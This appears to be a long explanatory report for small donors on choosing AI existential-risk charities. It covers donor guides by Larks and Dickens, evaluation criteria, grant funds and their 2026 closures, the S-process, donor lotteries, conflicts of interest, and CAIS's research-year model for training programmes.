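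No single publication now compares organisations across the whole field. Donors can instead use grantmakers' lists, organisations' own fundraising appeals, and guides by individuals such as Mowshowitz. In *Another take with more links* (2017), he argued for donating to MIRI, but told readers to do their own analysis and give to another cause if it led them there. He added that people with the right skills could do more by working on the problem than by donating.

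Mowshowitz published larger guides to nonprofits in 2024 and 2025, drawing on his work as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The 2025 guide groups organisations by type of work instead of ranking them all. He intended readers to start with their own view of what would help. He warned that he had too little time to investigate every group properly. He also thought small donors should not research for so long that they end up giving nothing.

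A guide like Mowshowitz's is more useful for finding organisations than for choosing between them. Its readers have to make the most important judgement themselves, which is whether research, policy or something else is most likely to work. Larks, by contrast, tried to say which organisation had done more with its money, and a reader could disagree with him about a particular paper.

### Why Dickens gives to campaigners

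Dickens wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can show it is safe. He thinks misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, is the largest existential risk, and he puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50%. Policy and advocacy receive much less money than technical research. He doubts that researchers will solve the problem in time, or that anyone knows how to write milder regulations that would prevent extinction. He still thinks milder rules could be useful steps. For example, monitoring large computing facilities would make it easier to shut down a dangerous system later.

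He calls his plan bad but less bad than the alternatives, and admits that he has no strong argument for this ranking. A large part of his case is therefore a judgement about which plan is least likely to fail. The funding gap is easier to check, but it shows only that advocacy is neglected, not that more money would make a ban likely.

In 2024 Dickens gave mainly to PauseAI US, which organises protests for a halt to advanced AI development. He had little evidence at the time that protests work. In 2025 he reviewed the research and became fairly confident that peaceful protests help, but the best studies covered nationwide protests, and PauseAI's are small. He also noted that its protests had not yet had any big visible effect, and treated this as slight evidence against them.

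For 2025 he listed every relevant organisation he could find and wrote about the strongest candidates. The table gives his main reasons for and against six of them.

| Organisation | What it does | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Protests, letter campaigns and some lobbying | Does work that almost nobody else does, with no support from grantmakers | No big visible effect from protests so far |
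| MIRI | Promotes its book on AI risk and studies how to enforce a ban | He has rated it highly for ten years | He prefers advocacy to policy research |
| Palisade Research | Shows policymakers what dangerous AI systems can do | The Survival and Flourishing Fund thinks it can use more money | Did not answer his emails about its finances |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Writes media articles and policy proposals | Publishes in international media, so its base in the Netherlands worries him less than it did in 2024 | Media outreach is not his favourite kind of work |
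| AI Safety and Governance Fund | Tests which messages about AI risk persuade people | Its earlier tests were cheap, and he had given it $10,000 | Unclear whether the work can expand |
| ControlAI | Lobbies British and American politicians | Open about its work and focused on extinction | Gifts are not tax-deductible |

He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He valued its letter-writing campaigns more than he had the year before, and suspected they might be its most important work. In May 2025, for example, it asked supporters to write to members of Congress opposing a proposed ten-year ban on regulating AI.

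Tax rules also affected the choice. Most of Dickens's charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which cannot give to political groups, so ControlAI was not competing with PauseAI US for the same dollars. He separately considered political donations, including to the congressional campaigns of Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who had sponsored AI safety laws in California and New York. Legal limits on such gifts can give small donors an advantage. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a well-funded advocacy group, told him that its political committee relies on small donations because nobody may give it a large one.

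One reader who had given almost $30,000 over the previous year wrote that Dickens's posts had inspired much of that giving. About 70% had gone to policy organisations, mainly Palisade. The reader accepted Dickens's argument for policy work but chose a different organisation than Dickens did, so agreeing on the kind of work does not settle which organisation to fund.

### Where Larks and Dickens disagree

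Larks also argued from neglect, so the main disagreement is about how policy gets made. He thought governments consult experts before writing rules on technical subjects, and would pass nothing useful until leading AI researchers agreed. He worried that researchers would see a campaign for regulation as ignorant, like opposition to genetically modified food or nuclear power. The two sides might then become enemies, as he thought had happened over climate change. He therefore wanted technical work good enough to win researchers over, and considered outreach to the general public "probably negative in expectation".

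Baum disputed part of this in 2019, arguing that a lot of policy coordinates an industry or sets standards without restricting research, so it need not provoke conflict. He also corrected Larks's claim that nuclear scientists were fairly happy with strict regulation. He thought recombinant DNA was a better example, because scientists supported limits on their own experiments. That example partly supports Larks, since regulation worked there with the scientists' support.

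Larks's position has weakened since then, because the laws that Wiener and Bores sponsored passed without the kind of expert consensus he thought necessary. But Dickens considers these laws far too weak to prevent extinction, so they are only limited evidence that his own plan can succeed. A law that requires a company to report on safety costs it much less than one that stops it building its next product, and companies would fight the second kind of law much harder.

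Both also had to decide what to do about work they could not judge well. Larks found strategy essays easier to evaluate than technical papers, but he thought the papers were worth much more and kept reading them. Dickens prefers lobbying to protest in principle, but he finds it harder to tell whether a particular lobbyist is doing any good, which was one reason he chose PauseAI US. Donors who prefer work they can check are less likely to be fooled, but if every donor did this, useful work that is hard to see from outside would get no money.

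### Testing the criteria they share

These donors disagree, but they look for similar things: a believable theory of change, capable people, a good track record, a use for more money, neglect by large funders and honesty about failure. Each criterion can help, but it can also mislead in a way that a donor can partly guard against.

Donors can use a theory of change to rule out an organisation whose success would barely matter. Dickens likes MIRI's policy research because it starts with what would prevent extinction and works back to the policies needed, whereas he thinks many groups start with what they could publish. But donors tend to find a plan convincing when they already share its assumptions. For example, Larks would have marked PauseAI US down for its theory of change, while Dickens marks it up. A donor can make a plan easier to check by asking what should have happened by next year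 if it is working. Larks wanted every organisation to publish a short list of goals each year and report how it had done on the previous year's list.

MIRI's 2017 record looked weak to Larks if he counted only finished papers, but much more productive, with research that might have been speeding up, if he included unfinished work MIRI had posted online. He counted only the finished papers because outsiders could judge them. A track record is most useful to a donor when the same people are still doing the same kind of work, and relying on it unavoidably favours older organisations. Larks accepted this and thought new groups should get money from people who know them well, as new companies do.

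Dickens gives MIRI credit for staying near the top of his list since 2015. Since then, MIRI has gone from proving theorems about idealised reasoning to promoting a book and advising on a global ban. Ten years of approval may show that he trusts its leaders' judgement, but it is weak evidence of how well they do their present job.

Judging people directly avoids some of these problems, especially when a group is too new to have results. Larks worried that funders who look for brilliant individuals end up backing good talkers and their own acquaintances. Dickens instead wants organisations to state loudly that extinction is their priority, because he thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. This test may exclude groups that care more about influence, but it also excludes groups that stay quiet because officials would otherwise stop listening to them.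 Anyone who wants his money can also learn to say that extinction is their priority.

Open Philanthropy looked at papers by MIRI's newest employees to find out what additional funding would achieve, since new money usually pays for new staff. Larks thought this could be a mistake. Productive new hires could mask a decline in the founders' output, just as a company can hide a failing core business by buying smaller, growing ones. A donor should probably look at the newcomers' work, which suggests what more money would buy, as well as the founders' work, which shows whether the organisation is still healthy.

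Simple ratios can also mislead donors. One reader of Larks's 2019 review divided MIRI's $6 million budget by the 18 staff Larks had listed and got $333,000 each, which seemed high. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff, which lowers the figure to $200,000. Many of them had joined during the year, so employing someone for a full year cost more than that.

Matching offers also make the next dollar look more valuable. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match gifts to MIRI up to $1.3 million. A $6,000 gift brings in another $6,000 only if other donors would not have used up the offer and the fund would otherwise have kept the money or spent it on something worse. Larks thought matching offers tied to one charity were somewhat dishonest for this reason, though he had once funded one himself.

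A small gift may matter more to an organisation that large funders ignore, but they may have ignored it because it isn't very good. Suppose half of all organisations are good, and a large funder supports 80% of the good ones and 30% of the others. An organisation it supports then has a 73% chance of being good, and one it doesn't support has a 22% chance. A small donor would do better giving to the unsupported organisation only if her dollar achieved more than about 3.3 times as much at a good organisation without the funder's support as at a good one with it. That is quite possible if the first is struggling and the second has plenty of money.

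If the funder refuses groups for reasons other than quality, such as avoiding political trouble, its refusal is only weak evidence about how good they are, and the donor needs a much smaller advantage. Someone who gives to PauseAI US because no grantmaker supports it should therefore try to find out why none does.

Dickens also uses neglect to compare AI safety with work on making AI good for animals. He supposes there is a 20% chance that an AI that serves humans well would still be bad for animals. That problem gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so he infers that an extra dollar may do more good there. This assumes that a dollar's value falls in proportion to the money already spent. Taken literally, that would make the first dollar for any unfunded idea almost infinitely valuable, even one nobody has funded because it would never work. Dickens does not go that far, and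 he still gives to AI policy because he thinks the particular projects he likes there are at least as neglected.

Honesty about failure is the hardest of these criteria to apply fairly. Larks praised FHI researchers for publishing a paper that concluded their own safety method would not scale up, because researchers rarely publish negative results. Donors have more reason to believe a group's reported successes when it also reports its failures. But a donor can easily punish honesty by favouring an organisation that hasn't disclosed its mistakes over one that has. Larks knew that an employee had stolen money from MIRI in 2009, but decided not to hold it against MIRI because whether he had heard of a financial scandal depended mainly on how well he knew the organisation.

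### An example with $6,000

A pledger with $6,000 might be choosing between three organisations. One researches how to control AI systems, one campaigns for a law requiring outside safety tests, and one trains new researchers. Each has a budget of $600,000, so her gift would equal 1% of the budget of whichever she chose.

She gives each group a number for how much of the danger from AI it would remove if it succeeded, where 100 means all of it. She multiplies this by the chance that it succeeds in time and by the share of her gift that would add to its work instead of replacing someone else's money. Multiplying works better than adding marks out of ten, because a group with no chance of success could still get 20 out of 30 for its other qualities. If she expects the decisive developments in AI within five years, her scores might be:

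| Organisation | Effect if it succeeds | Chance it succeeds in time | Share of gift that adds to its work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group | 50 | 10% | 80% | 4.0 |
| Research group | 40 | 10% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Training programme | 60 | 4% | 50% | 1.2 |

The training programme comes last because most of its graduates would start doing useful research too late. If she instead expects the decisive developments in fifteen years, the research has longer to produce results and the graduates have longer to build careers. She leaves the advocacy group's chance at 10%, because politicians will probably act or lose interest within a few years.

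| Organisation | Effect if it succeeds | Chance it succeeds in time | Share of gift that adds to its work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | 60 | 20% | 50% | 6.0 |
| Research group | 40 | 25% | 50% | 5.0 |
| Advocacy group | 50 | 10% | 80% | 4.0 |

The order has completely reversed, although the organisations have not changed. If she is unsure which timescale is right, she can average each organisation's two scores, weighted by how likely she thinks each timescale is. The advocacy group then comes first if she gives the longer timescale less than about a 58% chance, the training programme comes first if she gives it more, and the research group never comes first.

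Even that depends on the guess that half of a gift to the research group would replace other money. If she learned that another funder had dropped out and 80% of her gift would add to the group's work, the group's score would rise to 3.2 on the short timescale and 8.0 on the long one. The group would then rank first unless she was at least 83% sure of the short timescale.

A donor can't find out when the decisive developments will come, but she can ask a research group about its funding. She should ask for its budget, the money already promised and what it would cut without her gift, because asking only whether it needs more would tell her very little. When Larks showed his first review to the organisations in it, none suggested that they had enough money.

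## Should donors choose for themselves or give through a fund?

A pledger who scores organisations herself needs days of research for a $6,000 gift, and some of the information she needs is private. She could instead let a grantmaker choose, which for several years was the usual advice to small donors who cared about existential risk. That advice has become harder to follow because the two public funds that Giving What We Can recommended closed in 2026.

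### Why there is no GiveWell for existential risk

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is there an AI safety GiveWell*, someone asked for estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a particular group would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 2035. One respondent said nobody could estimate this with anything close to GiveWell's rigour, but thought people should make more rough estimates and offered to make some on commission.

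Other obstacles are practical. A Manifund employee wrote that people in AI safety know each other well, so they share opinions about organisations by word of mouth, and anyone who publishes criticism must be able to cope with the reaction. Large grantmakers do their own analyses but have little reason to publish them, since they will get funding anyway and publishing exposes them to criticism. The field also changes quickly. A line of AI research can go in and out of fashion in a few years, whereas one of the health trials GiveWell uses took eight years from start to publication.

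Larks stopped reviewing the field after 2021, when it had grown too large to cover in his free time, and in six years he never found a reliable way to check his judgements. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* later asked whether Manifund could take on the job. Its author spent about 20 hours on a field of more than 50 nonprofits, or at most 24 minutes each, and narrowed it to 13 that work on making superintelligent AI safe. Six of those were openly seeking donations, and the author was "pretty unsure" how to rank even those. Manifund has since published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTubers who cover AI safety, whose video views can at least be counted, but had no similar work planned.

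Until recently, small donors may not have given enough to justify paying for an evaluator. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, ran a public fund that received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. An evaluator who increased the good done with that money by 10% would have added as much as another $150,000 in donations, roughly the cost of one researcher. If Anthropic's founders gave $560 million a year to existential risk charities, as in the earlier illustration, the same improvement would be worth $56 million a year. The case for a public evaluator is therefore much stronger than it was in 2021, even though the numbers an evaluator would need are no easier to find.

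Another respondent in the forum discussion suggested, as a compromise, that an evaluator could state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. A donor who expects decisive developments in AI within five years could then use the estimates that assume this and ignore the rest.

### How the funds choose

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small, early grants, often to individuals. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Its managers spent most of their time on other work in the field, such as research or running organisations. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, defends this arrangement in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with the work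 to understand it deeply enough to back good ideas that other people overlook.

Parikh and his colleagues closed the fund in August 2026, partly because many other funders now make similar grants and partly because they considered their other work more valuable. Parikh also describes legal friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, and these took a lot of time and created legal risk for the charity. He gradually limited what he would consider. Donors could not easily see this, and might have assumed that a project without a grant was weak.

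EA Funds has replaced the old fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The new fund's strategy assumes that a lot of money will soon arrive and that too few organisations exist to use it. It supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI. Parikh wanted a new name because he thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of people who were leaving. By that reasoning, donors know little about how well the new fund chooses grants, although it has promised to publish quarterly reports on them.

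Longview's public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, looked for groups whose case most donors could understand or that would benefit from having many supporters. It too closed in 2026. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, running the fund well took sustained attention, and Longview's strength is advising major donors.

Some large funders now choose grants jointly. Longview and Founders Pledge helped to found a consortium for nuclear risk. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), the consortium chose 12 of the nearly 500 applications to its first open call, or about 2.4%. The average grant was $453,000. The low acceptance rate doesn't show that the consortium chose well, since many of the applications may have been poor.

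Manifund instead uses regranting, which gives individuals budgets to fund projects without persuading a committee. Someone who knows a researcher can then act quickly. For example, Manifund gave the research group Timaeus a start-up grant several months before Open Philanthropy funded it. Ordinary donors can also give to projects on the site, but they often have little information beyond the project's own fundraising appeal and perhaps the fact that other funders have not supported it.

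| Fund | Who decides | Size | Can a small donor give now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Part-time managers | Just under $35 million since 2017 | No, closed |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Longview's staff | Over $3.5 million since 2022 | No, closed |
| Transformative AI Fund | A full-time team | About $1 million to start | Yes |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | Giving What We Can, relying on other grantmakers | About $137,000, £76,000 and €17,000 granted in June and July 2026 | Yes, but some money may wait until 2027 |
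| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Founders Pledge's staff | $10.8 million in 2025, including related funds | Yes |

### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can does not have enough staff to assess individual charities, so it assesses the grantmakers who choose them. Its researchers identify the questions they need to answer to decide whether to rely on a grantmaker, check these with the grantmaker, and investigate until they can justify a decision. The results determine where its Risks and Resilience Fund sends donations.

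Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* examined the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund. It found that the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more funding. But the fund recorded too little of its reasoning and took too long to answer applicants, mainly because applications had grown faster than its capacity to assess them. Longview had solid processes, which generally worked as intended in the grants the researchers checked. They found no clear reason to prefer either fund, so the Risks and Resilience Fund planned to give half its money to each.

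These findings are modest. The argument for each fund rested partly on the researchers knowing of no clearly better option, and a fund can meet that standard by being the best of a poor selection. The researchers had also checked GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations and found only minor substantive problems, but neither risk fund gave them anything comparable to check. Giving What We Can spent only about ten researcher-days on each grantmaker, including planning, and acknowledges that it generally lacked deep expertise in their fields. In 2025 it listed re-evaluating both funds among its next priorities. By the time the funds closed, it had relied on the first evaluations for almost three years.

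Replacing them has been difficult. Giving What We Can reports in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it approached eight possible evaluators and only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready. Giving What We Can aims to finish evaluating that fund by December 2026 and to assess others in early 2027. Until then, it will hold at least part of what donors have given since October, so its usual promise to pass money on every quarter does not currently apply.

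Giving What We Can argues that a short wait is better than a poorly informed grant. Waiting is reasonable for donors who think their money will do as much good next spring as it would now. Donors who want to give sooner can use the Transformative AI Fund or Founders Pledge's fund, but Giving What We Can has not evaluated either.

### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, tries to avoid depending on one committee's opinion. Its "S-process" lets people who disagree direct the same pot of money. The S stands for simulation, according to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*.

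Each recommender reads applications and estimates how valuable the first dollar to each group would be, how quickly further dollars lose value, and at what point more money would be useless. Recommenders discuss and revise these estimates. The funder makes similar estimates for the recommenders, and these determine how much money each recommender directs. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to assign a small amount to whichever group they think would use the next dollar best, given what it has already received. The funder can adjust the result before accepting it.

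Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $100,000, and the only applicants are a research group and a campaign group. The table shows how valuable Ana and Ben think each extra dollar would be.

| Money the group already has | Research, Ana | Research, Ben | Campaign, Ana | Campaign, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $50,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| $100,000 to $150,000 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
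| $150,000 to $200,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ana and Ben take turns assigning $1,000 at a time. Both start with the research group, and after 50 turns it has $50,000, half from each. Ben now values the group's next dollar at 6 and the campaign's first dollar at 8, so he gives his remaining $75,000 to the campaign. Ana gives her remaining $75,000 to research. The research group ends up with $125,000 and the campaign with $75,000, even though Ana thinks the campaign is almost worthless.

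If the software used the average of their values, research would get $150,000 and the campaign $50,000. If both had to approve every grant, the campaign would probably get nothing. The S-process therefore helps groups that one person strongly supports, which may suit a field where a few unusual projects could do most of the good.

The fund's 2025 round combined the two approaches. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, and the software added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's values. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1.61 million for MIRI, of which $1.56 million came from the three recommenders in one track and none from the simulated recommender. FAR AI, a research group with broader support, received $919,000, including $676,000 from the simulated recommender. Recommendations totaled $34.3 million, more than the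 $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected.

Recommenders can exploit the system by hiding what they like. If Ben claimed that research was worthless, he would give his whole $100,000 to the campaign and leave Ana to pay for research. Each group would get $100,000, which by Ben's real values is about 7% better than the result if he had been honest. Discussion between recommenders makes this deception harder, and a funder who notices it can give Ben less money to direct next time.

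Oliver Habryka, who helped to develop the S-process, has built a platform based on it for many funders to use at once. *Lightcone Commons* explains how they share the cost of a project. Suppose two funders with equal budgets like the same project, and one would give it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. Each pays half of the first $100,000, and the second pays the remaining $50,000. The split is fair only if both funders disclose that they like the project.

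The platform expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. It looks for funders who are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in a round, which rules out most pledgers. Habryka estimates that funders need two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten to choose among evaluators they don't know, and about 50 to choose projects themselves.

### Donor lotteries

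Few people would spend 50 hours deciding where to give $10,000. A donor lottery lets them do the research only if they have enough money to make it worthwhile. Ten donors each put in $10,000, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the whole $100,000 goes. Each donor's expected giving is unchanged:

1/10 × $100,000 = $10,000.

If one of the ten donors would always choose mosquito nets, the lottery also leaves the expected amount for nets unchanged. But only the winner needs to do the research, so the group spends 50 hours on it instead of 500.

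If those 50 hours of research let a donor do 20% more good, they are worth $2,000 on a $10,000 donation, or $40 an hour. A well-paid donor could do better by working overtime and donating the earnings. On $100,000, the research is worth $400 an hour. The winner can also afford to join a platform such as Lightcone Commons, and charities are more likely to answer detailed questions from someone with $100,000 to give.

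If all ten donors agreed on who was best at choosing, giving that person the money would be better than drawing at random. But strangers often won't agree, and the lottery doesn't require them to trust each other's judgement. A donor who thinks the other nine would waste the money loses nothing in expectation by joining, because without the lottery those nine would have wasted their own $90,000 anyway.

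The lottery works less well if good opportunities are small. A project that needs $10,000 cannot use ten times as much, so the winner has to find several projects. The lottery may also disappoint people who give partly to learn about the field. Someone with a 10% chance of winning each year has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never winning in five years. Winners still have to decide whether to choose charities themselves or give to a fund.

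### Does a fund choose better?

EA Funds argues that most individuals would achieve more by giving through a fund. People outside the field mostly hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks, and these organisations tend to need extra money least. A fund that receives thousands of applications can find smaller projects and compare them. It may also hear in confidence that a founder treated colleagues badly or that a project's best researcher is about to leave. EA Funds has an interest in this argument because it is asking for donations, but it acknowledges that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities than it recommends.

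Fund fees are also low compared with the value of a donor's time. Lightcone Commons charges 5% on top of each grant, 2% for the evaluator and 3% for the platform. At that rate, $286 of a $6,000 donation would go to fees, far less than most professionals earn in 50 hours.

The main argument against relying on a few funds is that one fund's mistake affects everyone who gives through it. Suppose a fund has a 20% chance of overlooking a good project, while ten individual donors are worse judges and each have a 70% chance of overlooking it. If the donors decide independently, the chance that all ten miss it is only about 3% (0.7¹⁰). A good project that needs only one supporter would therefore be more likely to get support from the ten donors than from the fund.

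The same arithmetic makes giving independently riskier when a project could do harm, for instance by publishing research that helps people build dangerous AI. If each of the ten donors has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them funds it. Choosing separately is safer when the worst outcome is wasted money than when a project could backfire. Despite this risk, Lightcone Commons gives funders no way to block each other's grants, because Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to use the same platform.

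Real donors are less independent than those in this example, because many read the same guides. Pooling money can also delay grants. Lightcone Commons plans a funding round every three months, and applicants may take another job while they wait for an answer. To reduce such delays, some funders let trusted individuals make grants immediately. If someone gives a project $10,000 this way on Lightcone Commons, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into that person's budget.

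Accountability is the weakest part of the case for funds. Donors cannot see whether a fund has lowered the risk, so they need to see its reasons for making grants, but grantmakers often keep these private. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* could not find out why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus but not similar groups. The head of one rejected organisation claimed not to know what criteria Open Philanthropy used. EA Funds replies that some useful work requires privacy, and plans to report such grants only in totals. This would protect applicants, but donors would have to trust the managers on grants they cannot check.

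A fund still looks like the better choice for a pledger who doesn't know anyone in the field, provided it will spend the money soon and she shares its view of which work matters. She should probably choose for herself if she knows of a good project that funders have missed, or if she supports work that funders avoid, such as protests.

### Dependence on a few funders

Spreading money across several funds diversifies less than it seems. About half of a $6,000 donation to the Risks and Resilience Fund in September 2026 was to go to Longview's final round and half to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to distribute most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, alongside Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work.

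Transformer describes Coefficient as the biggest funder in this field, and the public funds are much smaller. Coefficient has given away about $4 billion across all its causes by Transformer's figures, which are lower than the Associated Press's. That is more than 100 times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its lifetime. Coefficient's decisions can therefore determine which kinds of existential risk work exist. If it loses interest in a subject, small donors probably couldn't replace its funding.

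When FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost grants promised by its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, and some had to return money it had already paid them. Suppose a charity spends $600,000 a year, gets $400,000 of it from one funder and has $200,000 in reserve. If that funder fails, the reserve will cover the gap for six months. If the charity also has to return $100,000, the reserve will last three months. A charity with ten equal funders would lose only $60,000 a year if one failed, and the same reserve would cover the loss for more than three years.

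Funders have tried to reduce this dependence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made about $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations conditional on charities raising money from other donors. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists diversifying the funding landscape as one of the aims. Coefficient now invites outside donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and told Transformer that it had raised over $300 million from them for global health and wellbeing. These donors make Coefficient less dependent on Moskovitz, but if they follow its advice, a charity it rejects is no better off.

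### Conflicts of interest

In a field this small, the people who understand a project often know the people running it. Giving What We Can started Longview's public fund in 2022 and wrote its publicity, then evaluated the fund the following year. It disclosed this and stopped managing the publicity. It argues that some conflicts of interest are nearly unavoidable in charity evaluation and that being open about them is what matters.

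The Long-Term Future Fund's closure raised the same problem, because Habryka was one of its managers and was now receiving its money on his own platform. Lightcone waived its 5% fee on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader of the closing announcement welcomed this but pointed out that bias in choosing grantees matters more than fees. Many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, which the reader thought was acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

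Some recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had similar ties. Two of the six on its Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. The Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, so almost all of MIRI's grant came from outside that track. The fund publishes recommendations by track, so donors can check this, although three of the twelve recommenders chose to remain anonymous.

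Money from AI companies' staff creates a harder problem. Anthropic's outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Transformer suggests that nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, might do this work. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to such reviewers. Karnofsky himself co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei.

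Donors can influence a reviewer without saying anything to it. Suppose a reviewer gets 40% of its income from Anthropic's employees and is deciding whether to publish a damaging report. Its staff know that they could lose their jobs if they publish it. Employees could also steer the field unintentionally by funding the kinds of safety work that leave their company free to grow. One forum commenter predicted that donors from the industry would be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them".

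Karnofsky argues on practical grounds for approaches that get companies to do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. He may be right that companies will adopt these more readily, but critics see motivated reasoning, since the approaches also suit Anthropic. PauseAI US makes a similar accusation against Coefficient. That accusation is hard to test, because a funder who honestly thought protests were ineffective would also have refused to support PauseAI US.

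The reporting on these conflicts depends on the same donors. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Longview has donated to Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which was also due to receive $783,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Transformer discloses its links to Coefficient and Longview in the article.

A reviewer could cap how much it accepts from the staff of any company it examines, and publish the cap. It would then need other donors to make up the difference. A pledger with no connection to an AI company can help even with a small gift, because the reviewer can accept her $6,000 without becoming less independent.

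## How is the effect of training and field-building programmes estimated?

The results of training programmes are easier to observe than those of most existential risk charities, because anyone can count the graduates and look up where they work. Estimating a programme's effect also requires knowing what those people would have done without it, which is much harder to find out. Evaluators have tried models, alumni surveys and publication records, but all of these depend heavily on guesswork.

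### What the programmes do and what a place costs

| Programme | What it offers | Who takes part | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks of research with a mentor in Berkeley, London or online | About 120 of 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 | More than $27,000 per place |
| ARENA | A five-week engineering course in London | 27 of 571 applicants in May 2026 | $12,000 per place |
| AI Safety Camp | Part-time research in online teams | About 100 people a year, many of them new to the field | $600 to $3,000 per place |
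| BlueDot Impact | Introductory courses | People considering work in AI safety | $35 million raised, no figure per place |
| University groups | Courses, discussions and advice | Students at one university | $350,000 for a large group in 2023, or about $2,300 per new student |

A language model screened out MATS applicants who clearly fell short, scored the rest against written criteria and passed the top 600 or so to the mentors, who chose their own fellows (MATS, 2026). MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* estimated that adding one fellow cost $20,000 to $25,000, but the stipend and computing budget alone now total $27,000. Neither figure includes the mentors' unpaid time.

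Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200, or about $1 million, for ARENA. ARENA taught 27 people in autumn 2025, and 55 more completed its two courses in the first half of 2026. If the grant paid for exactly these three courses, each place cost roughly $12,000.

Training programmes serve people at different stages, so a cheaper one is not necessarily better value. Someone might learn the basics from BlueDot, try research at AI Safety Camp and then apply to MATS.

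### A model that counts research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a model it had commissioned to compare field-building programmes. The model estimated how much useful research participants would do because of each programme, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), rather than how much the programme lowers existential risk.

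One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at the peak of their productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. CAIS weighted other work, so a year of it could count as more or less than one QARY.

| Adjustment | How CAIS weighted it |
|---|---|
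| Role | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | 1 for an average machine learning researcher, about 0.9 to 1.5 for participants in student programmes |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness 1, detecting hidden "trojan" behaviour in AI systems 10, making AI averse to seeking power 100 |
| Productivity | A share of the researcher's peak, for example about half midway through a PhD |
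| Leaving | The chance that the person still works in AI |
| Time | 20% less for each year of delay |

For each participant, the model multiplies these weights and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying) dt

It does this once with the programme and once without it. The difference is the programme's counterfactual effect.

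CAIS gives a simple example in which a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts work in two years and continues for 58 years. With the programme they would work on adversarial robustness, and without it they would work on something irrelevant to safety. Before any discount for time, the programme produces

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs,

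or 58 per $1 million. Applying the 20% discount reduces this to about 3 per $1 million, because most of the research happens decades later.

### What the model found

CAIS applied the model to four programmes for students, three for professionals and two hypothetical programmes. It compared them all with paying an exceptionally able researcher to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
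|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for secondary school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
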